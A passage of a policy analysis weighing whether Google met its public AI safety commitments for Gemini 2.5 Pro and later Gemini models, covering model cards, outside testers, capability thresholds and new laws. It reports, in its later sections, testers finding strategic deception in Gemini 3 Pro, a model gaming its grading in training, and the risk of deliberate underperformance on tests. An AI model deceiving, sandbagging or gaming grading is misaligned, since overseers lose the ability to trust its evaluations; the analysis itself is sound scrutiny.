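PauseAI's firmest accusation in its background document was that Google "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII by not stating whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. PauseAI accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I.

In April, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether UK AISI or its US counterpart had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither the model card nor the technical report named the outside testers. Google did not confirm that UK AISI had received the model until TIME asked in August, 157 days after the model became public. It also named three members of a "diverse group of external experts": Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior; Dreadnode, an AI security company; and Vaultis.

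However, "explicitly" is too strong, because Paragraph VIII does not require a separate explanation for each model, and Google had given a general one in its G7 report. According to that report, independent groups design their own tests and periodically report the results to Google's internal team and governance bodies. As an example, Google said that Gemini 1.5's testers had included domain experts and "a government body". A lenient reader could accept this as an explanation of how outsiders take part.

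But that example was two generations old. Readers in April 2025 could easily have assumed that a government body had also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, and UK AISI had not. Paragraph VIII includes the words "if at all" so that companies will admit when outsiders were not involved. Google could have done so in one sentence, without revealing dangerous information or trade secrets. Whether Google breached the paragraph's wording is arguable, but it clearly failed to fulfill the paragraph's purpose, and this is the best-supported charge in the letter.

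Google told TIME and Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It said its models undergo safety checks by UK AISI and other outside testers "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This may be true of the May and June versions, but it is misleading about the March model, which Google released to the public before sharing it with UK AISI. In these statements, Google gave no dates for the outside tests and did not address whether the US government had tested the model.

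### The White House and Hiroshima pledges

Google had made two earlier promises about public reporting. Both refer to individual releases more directly than the Seoul text does.

| Pledge | What companies should publish | For which models | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | A report with the safety evaluations conducted, major limitations, societal risks and results of adversarial testing | Significant public releases more powerful than the industry frontier | None |
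| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | A transparency report with "meaningful information", including details of safety evaluations | All new significant releases | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Public transparency" about how they implement the commitments | Frontier models in general | None for model reports |

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) provides the strongest case against Google. Companies committed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including evaluations of dangerous capabilities as far as they could responsibly disclose them. Google therefore can't defend itself by saying that a published framework is enough. Companies also committed to both internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, without the qualifier "as appropriate". Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly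 in scope, since the examples of the frontier at the time were models like GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The first card fell well short of such a report, but the White House text sets no deadline, and Google could say that it complied by publishing the longer card. The introduction comes closest to setting a deadline. It says that companies have a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", and that this means testing them and making the results public. The natural reading is that companies should publish the results by the time of release, but the introduction is a statement of principle, and the specific commitment below it does not repeat the point.

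The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is weaker because it describes itself as voluntary guidance and mostly sets out what organizations "should" do. But in the G7 report, Google directed readers to its model cards and technical reports for the results of safety evaluations, and its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then two days old, had no results on severe risks.

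### Why Google and not its rivals

Other companies that signed in Seoul did no better that year, and some did worse. When the letter came out, Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool in February, the same delay as for Google's first card. It also declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models were better on many benchmarks. That argument has some basis in the Seoul definition, but Google could hardly make it about a model it had advertised as its most intelligent.

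Singling out Google therefore looks a little unfair, especially as it had by then published more about dangerous capabilities than xAI had for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about the other cases but had focused on Google because DeepMind is in London, which is a sensible reason for a British group with British signatories. One could also argue that Google's better reputation made its lapse easier to miss, and that missing safety information matters more for a stronger model. None of this affects whether Google kept its own promises.

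The comparison weakens the signatories' claim that Google was "among the first to abandon" the standards. OpenAI's delay came a month earlier, and problems with access for government testers began even earlier. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that four large developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let the UK institute test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so.

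### The government's answers

UK ministers faced questions about Google's compliance before the letter. In June 2025, they were asked in a written parliamentary question whether the technology secretary would discuss it with the company. The minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied on 2 July, in the written answer *Google*, that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was in ongoing discussions with developers about their safety frameworks. Five days later, Clark gave the same answer when asked what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. She gave no assessment but welcomed Google's recent framework.

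Neither Google nor the government appears to have replied formally to the letter in public, though Google has made statements to the press. Parliament does not seem to have reached a view on whether Google broke its commitments. The House of Commons science committee has asked ministers whether voluntary commitments remain sufficient, but it did so after a separate incident.

When a company does not disclose details of testing, the government will not necessarily do so either. In October 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that UK AISI evaluates models before and after deployment, in voluntary collaboration with developers. Asked the following January which companies had given the institute models before release, Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. The institute aims to publish results where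 it can, but otherwise the public learns whether and when it tested a model only if the developer discloses this.

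## How Google's safety reports changed after Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had already improved its reporting by the time the parliamentarians wrote to Hassabis. On 1 August 2025, four weeks before the letter, it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to paying subscribers and published a model card with CCL results the same day. Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several hypotheses in parallel before answering.

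| Model | First access outside Google | Safety document | Judgment on the CCLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, subscribers | Model card, same day | CBRN undecided, others not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, public | Separate FSF report, November | None reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026, public | Model card, same day | None reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September 2026, restricted group | Model card, 13 October; report of over 90 pages, October | Cyber and biological CCLs reportedly not ruled out |
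| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, selected cyber defenders; public on 10 November | No card in Google's index on 23 November | None in the index |

The card dates for the Gemini 3 and 4 models come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, which lists the date each card was last updated, so some cards may have first appeared earlier.

The reports have become much longer. The expanded card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 17 pages, while Argon's report is several times as long as Gemini 3 Pro's. But Google hasn't treated every model the same way. In July 2026, five months after releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind still listed only Gemini 3 Pro's report on the page where it promised readers "the full results".

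Carbon is the more worrying case. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that Google would gather feedback from the cyber defenders and adjust its safeguards before releasing the model more widely. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced the wider release 13 days later. After another 13 days, the index, which is the obvious place to look, had no card for Carbon, though Google may have published the results elsewhere.

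### What the first separate report added

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the model's scores and explains how the company chose its risk scenarios. It also reports that outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model solved only 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges.

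The report was also Google's first to cover harmful manipulation, which Google tested with 610 people recruited online. Some talked to a chatbot about an assigned topic, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured how much their opinions had changed and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, and the two models did not differ significantly.

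For ML R&D, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two RE-Bench tasks and about the same on the others. It described the overall score as "substantially below" the alert threshold but didn't give the threshold. Deep Think had already averaged 0.96, almost matching the human-written solutions, so the threshold must be well above human performance on these tasks.

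The order of testing also seems to have improved. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the outside findings came after the public had the model. With Gemini 3 Pro, outside groups tested an earlier version, and Google says their findings informed its CCL decision. The new approach depends on Google being right that the final version was not materially more capable than the one the outside groups tested.

### The cyber threshold

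Like Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro were above the cyber alert threshold. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges on Google's benchmark of key hacking skills, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut in two of those 11, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them the intended way.

After that score, Google could no longer cite its models' failure on many of the hard challenges as evidence that they were below the CCL. It now relied on a second benchmark of 13 challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

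Replacing a test that a model has nearly mastered is sensible, and Google said it had commissioned the harder test because it expected the first to become inadequate. The new challenges are also more realistic. But like the old ones, they don't measure how much a model helps a human attacker, who can take over wherever the model gets stuck. Google described the results as preliminary and did not report how far the model got in each challenge.

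Google had a more direct way to estimate that help. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases, and asked experts what each phase cost and how much of it AI could automate. The total saving would then be

S = c<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>7</sub>a<sub>7</sub>

where c is a phase's share of the total cost and a is the fraction of that phase's cost that the model removes. Suppose all seven phases cost the same, and a model removes 80% of the cost of five phases but is useless in the other two. It would fail every end-to-end challenge, yet it would cut the cost of an attack by about 57%.

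Under version 2.0 of the framework, this imaginary model would clearly have been below the CCL, which required a tenfold saving. Version 3.0 replaced that figure with "sufficient uplift" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Whether a 57% saving is sufficient depends on how many more attacks would follow and how bad they would be. Google did not publish its estimates of the savings or say how large a saving would be sufficient.

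### What "cannot rule out" means

Google reportedly could no longer rule out that Argon had reached the cyber and biological CCLs. This is a formal status that Google explained in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google includes a safety margin in its judgments because its tests and its understanding of the threats are limited. If the evidence doesn't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, Google labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and promises to "mitigate accordingly".

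In practice, Google can no longer justify a release by pointing to what the model cannot do, and has to show that its safeguards work. The framework doesn't mention the "cannot rule out" status, though, so its requirements for a model at a CCL, such as a safety case, may not all apply. Google did prepare an internal safety case and add safeguards for Deep Think while the model's CBRN verdict was still open.

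The framework's clause on informing governments covers only models that Google has judged to have reached a CCL, so the status alone does not trigger it.

The CBRN chapter of Argon's report also has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", meaning that a model might recognize a test and do badly on purpose. Since Google clears models largely on the basis of what they fail to do, a dangerous model could pass this way. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

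Google was more confident about ML R&D. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research from Argon, although the model was automating some parts of the work.

### The CBRN threshold and its new definition

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had crossed the CBRN alert threshold and that the company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL. The model gave useful help at some stages of some routes to harm. Google released it with extra safeguards.

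On 22 September, 52 days later, version 3.0 of the framework redefined the CCL.

| | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "A low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| What with | "Dual-use scientific protocols" | "Reference scenarios" that Google selects |
| Required result | "A substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

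In November, Google said later analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think was below the CCL. It did not publish the analysis or say which definition it had used. It also said that Gemini 3 Pro had not even reached the alert threshold under the new definition, although that model scored higher than Deep Think on a set of biology questions.

Google says the new definition is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". There is a good case for this. A model can increase someone's ability to carry out an attack without leading to harm, because that person may still fail in the laboratory or never attempt one. Expected harm accounts for this because it is the probability of an attack multiplied by its consequences. The new definition is also stricter in one respect, since it covers people with more resources.

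Google's other evidence on Gemini 3 Pro also supports its verdict. Experts who questioned the model found that it mostly saved time and rarely offered anything new, and outside testers agreed. On a virology troubleshooting test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, its score was not statistically significantly higher than Deep Think's. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did laboratory work with either AI models or just the internet. That is the right kind of evidence, but the trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro.

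One reason to think Google relaxed its standard is that it changed the definition within weeks of finding that it could not clear a model under the old one. The new measure is also harder for outsiders to check. Google acknowledges that its estimates of expected harm are "highly uncertain" because there is so little data on such attacks, and it hasn't published the estimates.

The new wording is also ambiguous, because "at severe scale" could describe either the additional expected harm or the attack that causes it. Suppose a model doubles the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The model might meet the old definition, since this is arguably a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties. The additional expected harm is one death a year, which is far below the new CCL if the phrase describes expected harm, but the model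 may have reached the CCL if the phrase describes the attack.

Google probably had a better concept in mind when it revised its definitions, and it has not used the change to remove every warning. The cyber alert remained after the revision, Google kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro, and version 3.1 added a lower CBRN threshold in April 2026. If the reports about Argon are right, the new definitions can also lead to findings unwelcome to Google. But the revised definitions could still set a looser threshold, and Google has not shown that they don't. Google could have tested this by judging Gemini 3 Pro under both definitions and publishing the results.

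SecureBio found that the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, outscored every expert who had taken its virology test. It was the first frontier model SecureBio had evaluated to do so. A high score weakens any argument that a model lacks the knowledge needed to reach the critical capability level (CCL), though it doesn't show that the model has reached it.

### The letter's three demands

Google has largely met the first demand, to define deployment to include any model the public can use. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind defines external deployment as release to anyone outside Google, so a public model labeled "experimental" would still count as deployed. The exception for low-risk releases covers only small, private ones, so it could not have applied to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

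That exception may matter more now that Google has begun releasing its strongest models in stages. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was initially withholding Argon from the public. Carbon went first to members of Google's Fairwind Program for cyber defenders. Giving defenders a head start is reasonable, but the exception would allow Google to let a small group use a model before completing the full assessment. It isn't clear whether Google did this with either model.

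Google has not met the second demand, for a specific timeline. It published results on release day for Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a good timeline would require, but it has not promised to do so for future models, and Carbon shows why such a promise would be useful.

The third demand was for the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests. The Gemini 3 Pro report refers to the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", but Google's launch announcement said that UK AISI had received early access and that Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode had carried out independent assessments. This is a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Google gave the same names only months after the release. Google still gave no dates and did not say which findings came from which tester.

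### What the law now requires

Two sets of rules now cover much of what the Seoul commitments left vague.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers, almost certainly including Google, must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish their safety frameworks and explain any material change within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

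If this law had applied in March 2025, Google would have broken it by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The law doesn't exempt experimental models, although it doesn't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment. The law could also apply to Carbon, in which case Google missed the deadline if it hadn't published an equivalent report by the time it deployed the model. The missing index entry doesn't prove that Google missed the deadline, because a company may put the required information in another document.

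The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, has stricter rules for reporting to regulators than for publishing. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks by the time they put the model on the market. They can take up to 15 more working days if they act in good faith and provide an interim report. They must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code sets no deadline for it.

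Neither set of rules fully meets the demands in the letter. SB 53 requires Google to describe the role of outside evaluators, but not to name them or give the dates of their tests. Neither set requires a company to publish the score at which it would conclude that a model had reached a threshold.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Google's main reason for withholding information is the risk of misuse. In the Deep Think card, it declined to describe its CBRN threat models because they could help an attacker. That is convincing for the threat scenarios, which would show which steps Google considers most important, but much less so for the verdicts, the test dates or where an alert threshold sits on a hacking benchmark.

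Withholding the test questions is justified because models might train on them, but that risk doesn't justify withholding the scores. For the most sensitive tests, Google could let an independent group inspect the questions privately and publish an opinion on whether they support the verdict.

Of the reasons for withholding information, trade secrecy is the hardest for outsiders to assess, because only the company knows what it is protecting. Details of how Google gets the best performance out of a model might well help a rival, but an overall score on a safety test would reveal very little beyond what a rival could learn by using the model. SB 53 offers a reasonable compromise. It lets companies remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for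 five years.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay that covers Gemini 3 Pro's report along with those of other companies, argues that an outsider should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behavior to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. For Gemini 3 Pro's cyber verdict, a reader can see the measurements, 11 of 12 and 0 of 13, and the claim that the model was below the CCL, but not the rule that connects them. Google could publish that rule without revealing any test questions.
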